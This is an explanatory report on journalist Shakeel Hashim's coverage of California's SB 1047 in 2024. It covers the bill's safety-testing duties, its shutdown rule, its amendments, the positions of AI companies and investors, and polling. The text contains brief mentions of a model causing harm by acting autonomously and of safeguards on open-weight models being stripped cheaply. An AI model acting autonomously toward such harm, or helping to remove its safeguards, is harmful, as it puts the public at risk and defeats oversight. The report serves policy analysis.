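# Shakeel Hashim's Transformer coverage of California's SB 1047, 2024

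## The bill, the newsletter and the first lobbying reports, February to July 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Between the bill's introduction and the veto, venture capital firms, trade associations and most of the large AI companies joined a lobbying fight over it. The journalist Shakeel Hashim covered that fight in his newsletter, Transformer, and afterwards offered an explanation of why the bill failed.

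In the California legislature, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes or campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose one-sentence statement of May 2023 listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

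### What developers would have had to do

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, applied to any "covered model". A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly ten times what the most advanced models of the day had used, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained with that much computation. The second criterion meant that the bill would still have covered a company that used better training methods to reach the same performance a few years later at a fraction of the cost.

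The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. The definition also covered other threats of comparable severity.

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could enable one of those harms in a way that would be much harder without it. One accepted ground for the determination was that the model would score below an existing and plainly harmless model on every relevant benchmark. A developer that made the determination certified its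 reasons to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

Every other developer needed a written safety and security protocol before training. It had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm if it did. By June the text included a note that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The protocol also had to name the tests and results that would provide that assurance, account for capabilities that outside experts could bring out by training the model further, and give enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not start training.

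Once training finished, the developer had to test the model's capabilities. If it still could not make the determination, it had to put safeguards in place before release, and it could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. It then had to submit yearly compliance certificates, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

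The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The introduced text defined this as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do this easily. The requirement was alarming for companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, because they cannot switch off other people's copies. Critics and Senate Judiciary Committee staff both called the provision a kill switch. The duty to prevent misuse also covered derivative models, so the original developer had to take precautions against what other people might build from its work.

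A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have reviewed the certificates, issued standards, accredited outside auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

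The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. A developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. A court could even order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In the introduced text, that limit is in the paragraph on injunctions and does not apply to the fines. The state could therefore have fined a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred, a power known as pre-harm enforcement.

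Most of this remained in the bill through the spring. The April version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), authorised developers to make the safety determination, which the February text had required them to attempt. By early June, the bill used the term "limited duty exemption" for the result. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Midha and Harris (2024) said in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that the bill had attracted little attention until then.

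### The June amendments

On 5 June, Wiener made his first changes to the bill since the Senate vote. A covered model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train at average market prices for cloud computing. A model could no longer qualify through its benchmark performance. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, argued in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* that a dollar figure had the same basic flaws as the computing threshold. But the change was substantial. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a model of a given size can fall below $100 million, and the bill would then exclude a model that the February text would have covered.

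The same version also covered fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on new data. If another company fine-tuned a covered model, the result counted as a derivative of the first developer's model unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original.

A second round followed within two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed replacing the 25 per cent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Responsibility would pass to anyone who used at least that much computation to fine-tune a model. Committee staff warmly supported the bill but doubted that the threshold was in the right place. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that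 language models process. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. The original developer would therefore have had to vouch for its model even after modifications many orders of magnitude larger than those known to matter, and the staff wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". Open-weight developers had been making a similar complaint. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027, while leaving the $100 million figure for the legislature to change.

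The committee also proposed to abolish the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had called it a catch-22, because a developer had to judge the capabilities of a model that did not yet exist. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing, but its solution, which the Chamber did not want, was to make every developer of a covered model write a protocol and assess the risks. Developers would also need outside audits from 2028, and a five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the division. The full shutdown requirement would extend only to derivatives that the developer controlled, and the staff assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

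In defending the bill, the staff wrote that it affected only models costing more than $100 million, but their draft was slightly broader. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations also counted as a developer, and the draft set no separate minimum cost for that case. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, which is less than the figure supporters quoted but still far more than most startups could afford. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next amended versions to 20 June and 3 July.

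### Transformer and its editor

Hashim produced Transformer almost alone in 2024. He sent a weekly briefing, a long list of short items under headings such as "Policy", "Influence" and "Industry", and published reports and interviews between briefings. The archive page of Transformer (2024) for July to early September has his byline on every piece but one.

He worked at Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI and is now the newsletter's parent organisation. In an interview with Filan (2025), episode *38.4* of the podcast AXRP, Hashim said he was grants director and journalist in residence there. Transformer's "About" page lists earlier jobs at the *Economist*, Protocol and Finimize, and as head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism. The last job is the most relevant to his standpoint, because effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful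 ways of doing good, and many of its members have long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a top priority.

In Transformer's launch post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated" and said that AI needed regulation. He also disclosed, as a conflict, that part of the Tarbell Fellowship's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism. Tarbell now publishes Transformer, and Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry last updated in July 2026, also lists the Future of Life Institute among its backers, with the date 2024. The institute wanted much stronger restraints on AI than SB 1047 contained, and had organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

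Readers have more reason to question Hashim's choice of subjects than his figures, which mostly came from public records. An editor who wants regulation will tend to look harder at the money opposing a bill than at the money supporting it. Hashim did give some coverage to the interests of the bill's supporters. On 19 July Transformer relayed a Pirate Wires story that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and a leading advocate of the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety services. Hashim commented that the firm seemed well placed to profit from the bill's compliance rules, and printed Hendrycks's denial that it planned to offer the kind of audits the bill would require. But this was a short item about another outlet's reporting, whereas Transformer ran its own investigations of the bill's opponents.

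### The first two lobbying reports

Transformer's 24 May briefing, published three days after the Senate vote, already mentioned lobbying over SB 1047 in its subtitle. On 5 July, Transformer reported that a16z had launched a "Stop SB 1047" website and the startup incubator Y Combinator had released a letter from founders opposing the bill, but the Assembly Judiciary Committee had still passed the bill. The item quoted Wiener's (2024) reply to both firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

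The first full report, "Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill", followed on 10 July. Two days later, Hashim set out its argument in Transformer's weekly briefing. He wrote that the two investment firms claimed to speak for "the little guy", but that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill and many opposed it. An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Hashim added that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill themselves or members of organisations that were, including TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress.

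The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirms that all three trade groups were registered opponents. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a report for *Fortune*, independently described "frantic pushback" from leaders across the industry. Hashim's inference from the trade groups to their members is weaker. Companies join such bodies for many reasons and do not sign off on every letter, so treating members as opponents lumps Google, which had stated its opposition, together with firms that had not yet taken a public position. Anthropic would set out its position later that month. The venture capitalists' talk of "the little guy" had some basis, since the National Federation of Independent Business and a coalition of small and disabled-veteran businesses had registered against the bill. But Hashim did establish that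 small firms were far from alone in opposing it, and that some of the richest companies in the world stood to gain if the campaign against it worked.

Hashim's next Transformer report, *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, published on 15 July, examined the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that had earlier campaigned against antitrust measures aimed at large technology companies. Using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on the company's platforms, he found that the group had spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads about AI regulation from February to June, and that between 6 and 7.5 million people had seen them. The group repeatedly argued in the ads that regulation would harm small businesses and that China would overtake the United States in AI. One ad described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Many urged people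 to write to their representatives, and the group supplied a template letter.

Hashim objected that this was "starkly at-odds" with public opinion, citing a poll in which voters of both parties preferred a careful approach to AI over a race for first place. The poll is evidence about what voters want, so it doesn't test the ads' claim that regulation would help China.

The headline also called American Edge "Meta-funded", which the evidence supports only for earlier years. Tax records and reporting by CNBC showed that Meta gave the group $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The group received another $47.5 million in 2021–22, but Hashim noted that the law allowed it to keep the donor secret. He had no record of who paid for the 2024 ads. Meta did not respond to his questions, and the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, replied with a statement about China's ambitions that did not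 mention Meta. Meta's earlier donations make its continued support plausible but do not prove it.

The connection to SB 1047 is even weaker. Hashim noted that the ads did not specify which "misguided legislation" the group opposed, and he never mentioned the California bill in his article. The complaint in the template letter was about "anti-innovation legislation in Washington", which suggests that the target was Congress.

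## Amendments and positions, July to September 2024

In his July reports, Hashim counted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the companies fighting SB 1047 directly or through their trade groups. Anthropic (2024) then set out its own position in a letter on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had to pass the bill before the full Assembly could vote on it. Three days later, Hashim reported in Transformer's weekly briefing that the company "came out against SB 1047 in its current form".

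### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions against catastrophe worked, so a state agency might well prescribe the wrong ones. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence, a voluntary plan for testing models and adding safeguards as the models become more dangerous. The company's leaders had spent months drafting the policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

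Anthropic proposed that every developer of a model costing more than $100 million write and publish its own safety plan. The state could punish a company for having no plan, ignoring its plan or lying about it, but could not dictate the plan's contents. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The drawback is that the state could do little about a weak plan before a catastrophe happened, unless one was imminent.

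Anthropic's letter was headed "Support If Amended", a milder label than the "opposed unless amended" recorded for Google. But the company wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form", which is close to Hashim's wording. It promised support only if the legislature made every change on a long list, and said it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

Hashim's summary was therefore defensible but incomplete. He listed Anthropic's main requests but left out its promise of support, its view that the bill's aims were worthy, and its doubt that companies had enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks by themselves. He also quoted Anthropic as saying the bill "could blunt America's competitive edge", which is not in the letter and presumably came from a separate company statement.

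Anthropic had declined to support the bill unless Wiener rewrote much of it. Other writers described this position in opposite ways. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* described Anthropic as supporting the bill if it was amended, while The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Controversial SB-1047 AI Bill Has Silicon Valley on High Alert* described the company as initially opposed.

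### The amendments of 15 August

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener had proposed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table lists Anthropic's main requests and the result of each. The last two results are based on Anthropic's complaint in August that the amendments had not addressed those requests.

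| Provision | Anthropic's request in July | The bill after 15 August |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement | Only for having no plan, not following it or lying about it, or for an imminent catastrophic risk | Fines on developers only for harm or an imminent threat to public safety; court orders still possible earlier |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it, and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | Abolished, but its main powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
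| Perjury | Remove it | Removed |
| Reasonable care | Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" throughout, with the quality of the plan as a factor |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Remove them | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 15 days | Still 72 hours |

Wiener conceded more to the companies on fines than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic would have let the state punish a developer for lying about its safety plan even if no one had been hurt. According to Calvin, the new text let the state fine a developer only if its violation caused harm or an imminent risk.

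Wiener conceded less to them on the regulator. The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, took over the power to adjust the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. Its rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Frontier Model Division could only have offered guidance. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine.

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care altered what a developer had to show. Reasonable assurance concerns the result, specifically how confident a developer can be that its model will not cause a disaster. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, concerns conduct, so a developer meets it by taking the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, even if something later goes wrong.

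Two further changes responded to complaints about the June text. That draft had set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Under the amended bill, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. Developers also no longer had to specify their tests before training began, only to record them before releasing the model, when they would know more about what it could do.

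In the TechCrunch report *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted Wiener as saying he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version about halfway between the original bill and the one it had proposed. It now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

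Anthropic thought it could manage the cost of complying. It valued the requirement that companies adopt safety plans and be honest about them, since some had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. Its remaining worries were mostly about how officials might use the bill. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce any part of it before harm occurred. Auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, under rules the Government Operations Agency had yet to write. Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, because they had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

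The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) noted that Anthropic's position was not an endorsement. It was still a significant shift, and it made Anthropic harder to cite as a leading AI company that could not tolerate the bill.

Some supporters of regulation thought the amendments had ruined the bill. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of AI training data. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They compared the new enforcement rules to holding an oil company accountable for negligent drilling only after a spill.

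The comparison is fair for fines but too strong for the bill as a whole. The bill let the state fine a developer over an imminent threat and seek a court order before any harm, which Anthropic disliked. It also required developers to write safety plans and undergo audits. But a company with a poor plan and no accident would probably have paid nothing, and a fine imposed after a catastrophe may be far smaller than the damage.

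### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. In a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thinly. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

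Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety plans, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models, but it objected to a state running them and did not say what was wrong with the duties. Brice (2024) reported in *Fortune*'s *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that Wiener also called the threat that companies would leave California a "tired argument". The bill would have applied to any company offering its models to Californians, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas.

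The argument for federal rules was stronger, but it depended on whether Congress would act. Anthropic also thought the federal government might be the better regulator in theory, but expected Congress to be too slow. OpenAI was backing another California AI bill, AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content, according to a Reuters report quoted in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. Its letter also left deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

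In June, Meta policy executive Rob Sherman had sent Wiener a five-page letter complaining that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a direct interest in the second point because it releases its Llama models with open weights. The Markup reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. It also noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

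Meta complained about missing standards and Anthropic objected to pre-harm enforcement, but both argued from the premise that the science of testing models for catastrophic risk was immature. Meta concluded that the state could not reasonably demand the tests, while Anthropic concluded that companies should design their own and be held responsible for the results. After 15 August the bill was closer to Anthropic's position, though not close enough for Anthropic to endorse it.

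The trade associations also remained opposed after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a letter from the Chamber and its allies, told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the revised bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from another industry coalition, dismissed the harms as theoretical and cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it does not address most of the bill's concern, because a person could use a model to help build a weapon without the model learning anything independently.

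A few critics wanted to improve the bill. On 8 August, Mozilla and the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener, saying they shared his aims but the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024).

### Researchers on both sides

The bill's best-known academic supporters wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders on 7 August. They were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum". The bill required no licence or permission to train or release a model, and relied on companies to assess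 their own risks. Some investors called those risks science fiction, and the professors replied that a company that believed this should not mind being accountable for them. This reply is incomplete, because a company would have to pay for audits and safety plans whether or not the risks were real.

Hashim reported the letter on 9 August and wrote that the four considered it a "historic mistake" not to pass the bill's basic measures. They had actually warned against removing those measures, which could mean weakening the bill as well as defeating it. Eight days after they wrote the letter, the committee removed the new regulator and most of the fines that could be imposed before any harm occurred. All four still supported the amended bill, and in early September they joined a larger group of academics in urging Newsom to sign it.

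Hashim also noted in his 9 August briefing that a group of University of California faculty and students opposed the bill. He gave them half a sentence, while he quoted the supporters' letter twice. The Markup reported more of the academic case against the bill, citing Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the data and AI company Databricks. Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. But by his own ranking, three of the top six open-source models already came from China, with no such law in force. This suggests that the American lead was fragile, but also that factors other than the bill would decide who kept it.

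### The summer break and the votes

In the same briefing, Hashim told readers that he was taking a few weeks off from the newsletter for new projects and travel. Transformer did not publish again until 6 September. The amendments, both letters of 21 August and the final votes came during this break.

When Hashim returned, he reported that the legislature had "overwhelmingly passed" the bill and listed its new supporters. He did not mention the amendments, OpenAI's letter or Anthropic's second letter. Someone who relied on Transformer alone would have believed at that point that Anthropic still opposed the bill and that the bill still included the Frontier Model Division.

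On 17 September, Hashim and the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *Lies and deception*, their investigation of the campaign against the bill. They described the change to reasonable care, in a parenthesis, as "an even lower standard", and said that OpenAI's letter "makes few actual arguments against the bill". That undersells the letter, because OpenAI made several arguments in it, though they were about which government should regulate AI. Hashim and Lovely did not answer those arguments in the article.

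The Assembly voted on 28 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the result as 49 to 15, while some other accounts give it as 41 to 9. The counts probably differ because Assembly members who miss a roll call may add their votes later the same day if the outcome doesn't change. Forty-one is the smallest possible majority in the 80-member house, so 41 to 9 looks like the count when the result was first announced. Eight members would then have added votes in favour and six against.

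*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the Senate approved the Assembly's changes to the bill by 29 to 9. "Overwhelmingly" is a reasonable word for these margins, but the Senate had passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, so it lost support there even after Wiener had softened it. The Assembly total was also five votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

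### September's endorsements

The bill then went to Newsom, and its supporters spent September trying to show him how many people wanted it. On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement of support, as reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Hinton, who used to work at Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems.

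Hashim's description, "over 100 current and former employees", was accurate, but fewer were openly contradicting their own employers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, counted 37 at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These companies employed thousands of people, so the signatories may not have been typical, but the statement does show that some people who knew the work from the inside considered the testing practicable, which several of the companies disputed.

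Employees also had a stake in the whistleblower protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier in 2024, told The Markup that he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

Transformer reported further endorsements on 13 September, from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a group that supports women running for office. Two weeks later, Hashim reported that more than 125 Hollywood figures, including J. J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, had urged Newsom to sign. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the sponsors as counting more than 180 artists by the time of the veto. Actors have no special knowledge of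 whether a safety test works, but their support mattered politically because it gave a governor with national ambitions a well-known constituency to weigh against the technology companies.

Hashim's September briefings gave the bill's supporters more prominence than its opponents. On 27 September he recommended "some good op-eds", and both that he quoted supported the bill. Axios's report on the employees' statement also noted that opponents included OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco and the US Chamber of Commerce.

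### The polls

On 26 July, Hashim reported that 59 per cent of California voters supported SB 1047 and 20 per cent opposed it, and that tech workers liked it more than the average voter did. He did not name the pollster, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. On 9 August he cited a second poll, this time naming the institute, in which 65 per cent supported the bill "as currently written", meaning before the amendments. He did not give the question's wording in either briefing.

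Most voters had never read the bill, so the wording of poll questions matters a great deal. In a later poll, the institute told people that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. This is a fair summary, but it omits the objections to the bill and refers to appropriate precautions, which few people oppose.

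The California Chamber of Commerce went much further in the other direction with its poll, telling respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that some people expected companies to leave the state. After hearing this, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. Lovely called this a push poll, one designed to change opinions rather than measure them, in an article for *The American Prospect* listed in his *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*. Describing small startups as the target was misleading because the bill was aimed at models costing more than $100 million.

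The sponsors had their own polls. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that 82 per cent of California voters supported the bill's core provisions, and the sponsors later used a figure of 77 per cent. Taken together, the polls are good evidence that Californians liked the idea of making AI companies test for disasters, but much weaker evidence of a settled view on SB 1047 itself, since the answer changed so much with the description. Hashim reported the favourable numbers without this caution. On 6 September he also cited, as a consideration for Newsom, polling that suggested voters would blame the governor personally for a future AI catastrophe if he vetoed the bill.

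## The investigation of opponents' claims, September 2024

*Lies and deception* appeared less than two weeks before Newsom's deadline to sign or veto SB 1047. In it, Hashim and Lovely accused a16z of building its campaign against the bill on "misleading claims and outright lies", which academics and politicians had then repeated. Hashim wrote in Transformer's next weekly briefing that they had "exposed" this. Neither writer was neutral on the bill. A month earlier, Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, had accused AI industry leaders of wanting regulation only until someone tried to regulate them.

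The article is short and deals with several claims in a sentence or two each. Wiener and a16z had already argued about most of them at length. On 1 July Wiener (2024) wrote to Y Combinator and a16z to correct what he considered false statements. On 2 August a16z (2024) replied in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Hashim mentioned the reply in his 9 August briefing, but he and Lovely left it out of their article and reported only that the firm had not responded to their request for comment.

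Wiener amended the bill repeatedly over the summer, so whether a statement about it was false often depends on when someone made it.

### Proving that a model is safe

The article's best-supported accusation concerns the bill's safety standard. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview that a16z published on 19 June, Midha (2024) said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any hazardous capability. He called this an impossible standard. But the State of California's 5 June draft required "reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. An outdated draft is unlikely to explain Midha's claim, because he also discussed the $100 million threshold, which Wiener had added in the same round of amendments.

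Hashim and Lovely overstated their rebuttal when they wrote that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. Under the April draft, a developer seeking exemption from most of the bill's duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Other developers had to name tests that could exclude that possibility. This standard was stricter than reasonable assurance and closer to Midha's description, although the word "reasonably" still kept it well short of proof.

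By August a16z had changed its argument. Ramaswamy quoted the sentence about certainty and complained that the bill did not explain what reasonable assurance did mean, which was a fair point about an unfamiliar legal term. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, noted that reasonable care had hundreds of years of precedent behind it and reasonable assurance did not. It also judged that the exaggerated version of the complaint had probably helped to get the standard changed. The exaggeration continued after the change. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "demanding unrealistic guarantees", although it now required only reasonable care.

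Midha told founders that the bill required something it did not. He could honestly have argued instead, as Meta and Anthropic did, that the science of testing was still immature.

### The shutdown rule and open source

Hashim and Lovely wrote that a16z's other big claim was that the full shutdown provision would kill open-source AI, but they did not quote the firm saying so. Midha had predicted in June that open-source research would be "completely crushed", but he blamed legal risk and never mentioned the shutdown provision. a16z also warned in an open letter that month that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

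To rebut the claim, Hashim and Lovely quoted Wiener as explaining that the bill had "never required" developers to be able to shut down derivative models outside their control. Wiener had been more cautious in his letter, where he wrote "we believe" just before the passage they quoted. He had reason to qualify the statement, because the April draft did not specify whose computers the rule covered and could be read to include other people's.

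On 5 June, Wiener limited the shutdown rule to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. He also exempted models released under a licence open to everyone. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked this exemption to the worries of open-source developers. The next draft replaced that wording with a limit that covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer" but attached no such condition to the covered model itself. a16z argued that a developer would therefore need to be able to shut down every covered model, even one it no longer controlled.

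Brookings found this draft ambiguous. The draft counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, which supported Wiener's reading, but it used the words "a covered model" without qualification, which supported a16z's. Wiener resolved the ambiguity in August by adding the missing condition. Brookings was less reliable on the bill's history, since it wrote that previous versions had "unambiguously" required developer control, which the April wording did not.

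In an op-ed for *Fortune* in early August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Hashim and Lovely called this false. But Li was writing about an ambiguous draft, before an amendment removed the basis for her reading. Her reading of that draft was arguable, and her prediction about its effects was disputable.

Opponents had a better argument about open source, which the article did not address. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a developer who openly released a dangerous model had failed to take reasonable care, and a cautious company might keep such a model closed. How much the bill would have added to the pressure to keep models closed depended on how much pressure existing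 negligence law already created.

### Prison for developers

Y Combinator's founders' letter made the most alarming claim, which was false. As Wiener quoted it, the letter warned that a penalty of perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". He answered that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not qualify. Brookings reached the same conclusion from California's legal test, and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove. The 5 June draft also excused good-faith errors about the limited duty exemption, provided that the developer reported them promptly and stopped operating the model until it complied.

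Hashim and Lovely also criticised a16z for saying that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" without explaining that criminal liability applied only to people who lied to the government. This criticism is only partly fair, because a16z did tell readers in the introduction to the interview with Midha that the criminal risk came from perjury, for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the state. Midha's own account was more misleading than the sentence they criticised, because he described criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad".

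Ramaswamy defended the warning in a16z's August letter. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But he objected that executives would have to swear to inherently imprecise things, such as the size of a possible catastrophe, and might be prosecuted for leaving out some remote danger. He predicted that lawyers would then advise them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. That prediction is plausible. The fear of prosecution is hard to reconcile with his concession, though Brookings mentioned a related worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

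Wiener had removed the perjury penalty in August, which ended the dispute before Hashim and Lovely published, but they did not tell their readers this.

### The burden on startups

Hashim and Lovely wrote that a16z had led people to think the bill would burden startups, although it was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train. a16z gave a three-part answer.

Ramaswamy pointed out that some startups, including several in a16z's portfolio, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Wiener's statement that the bill did not apply to startups was therefore too simple. But the bill would have covered a startup only if it spent $100 million on computing power for one model, however much it had raised.

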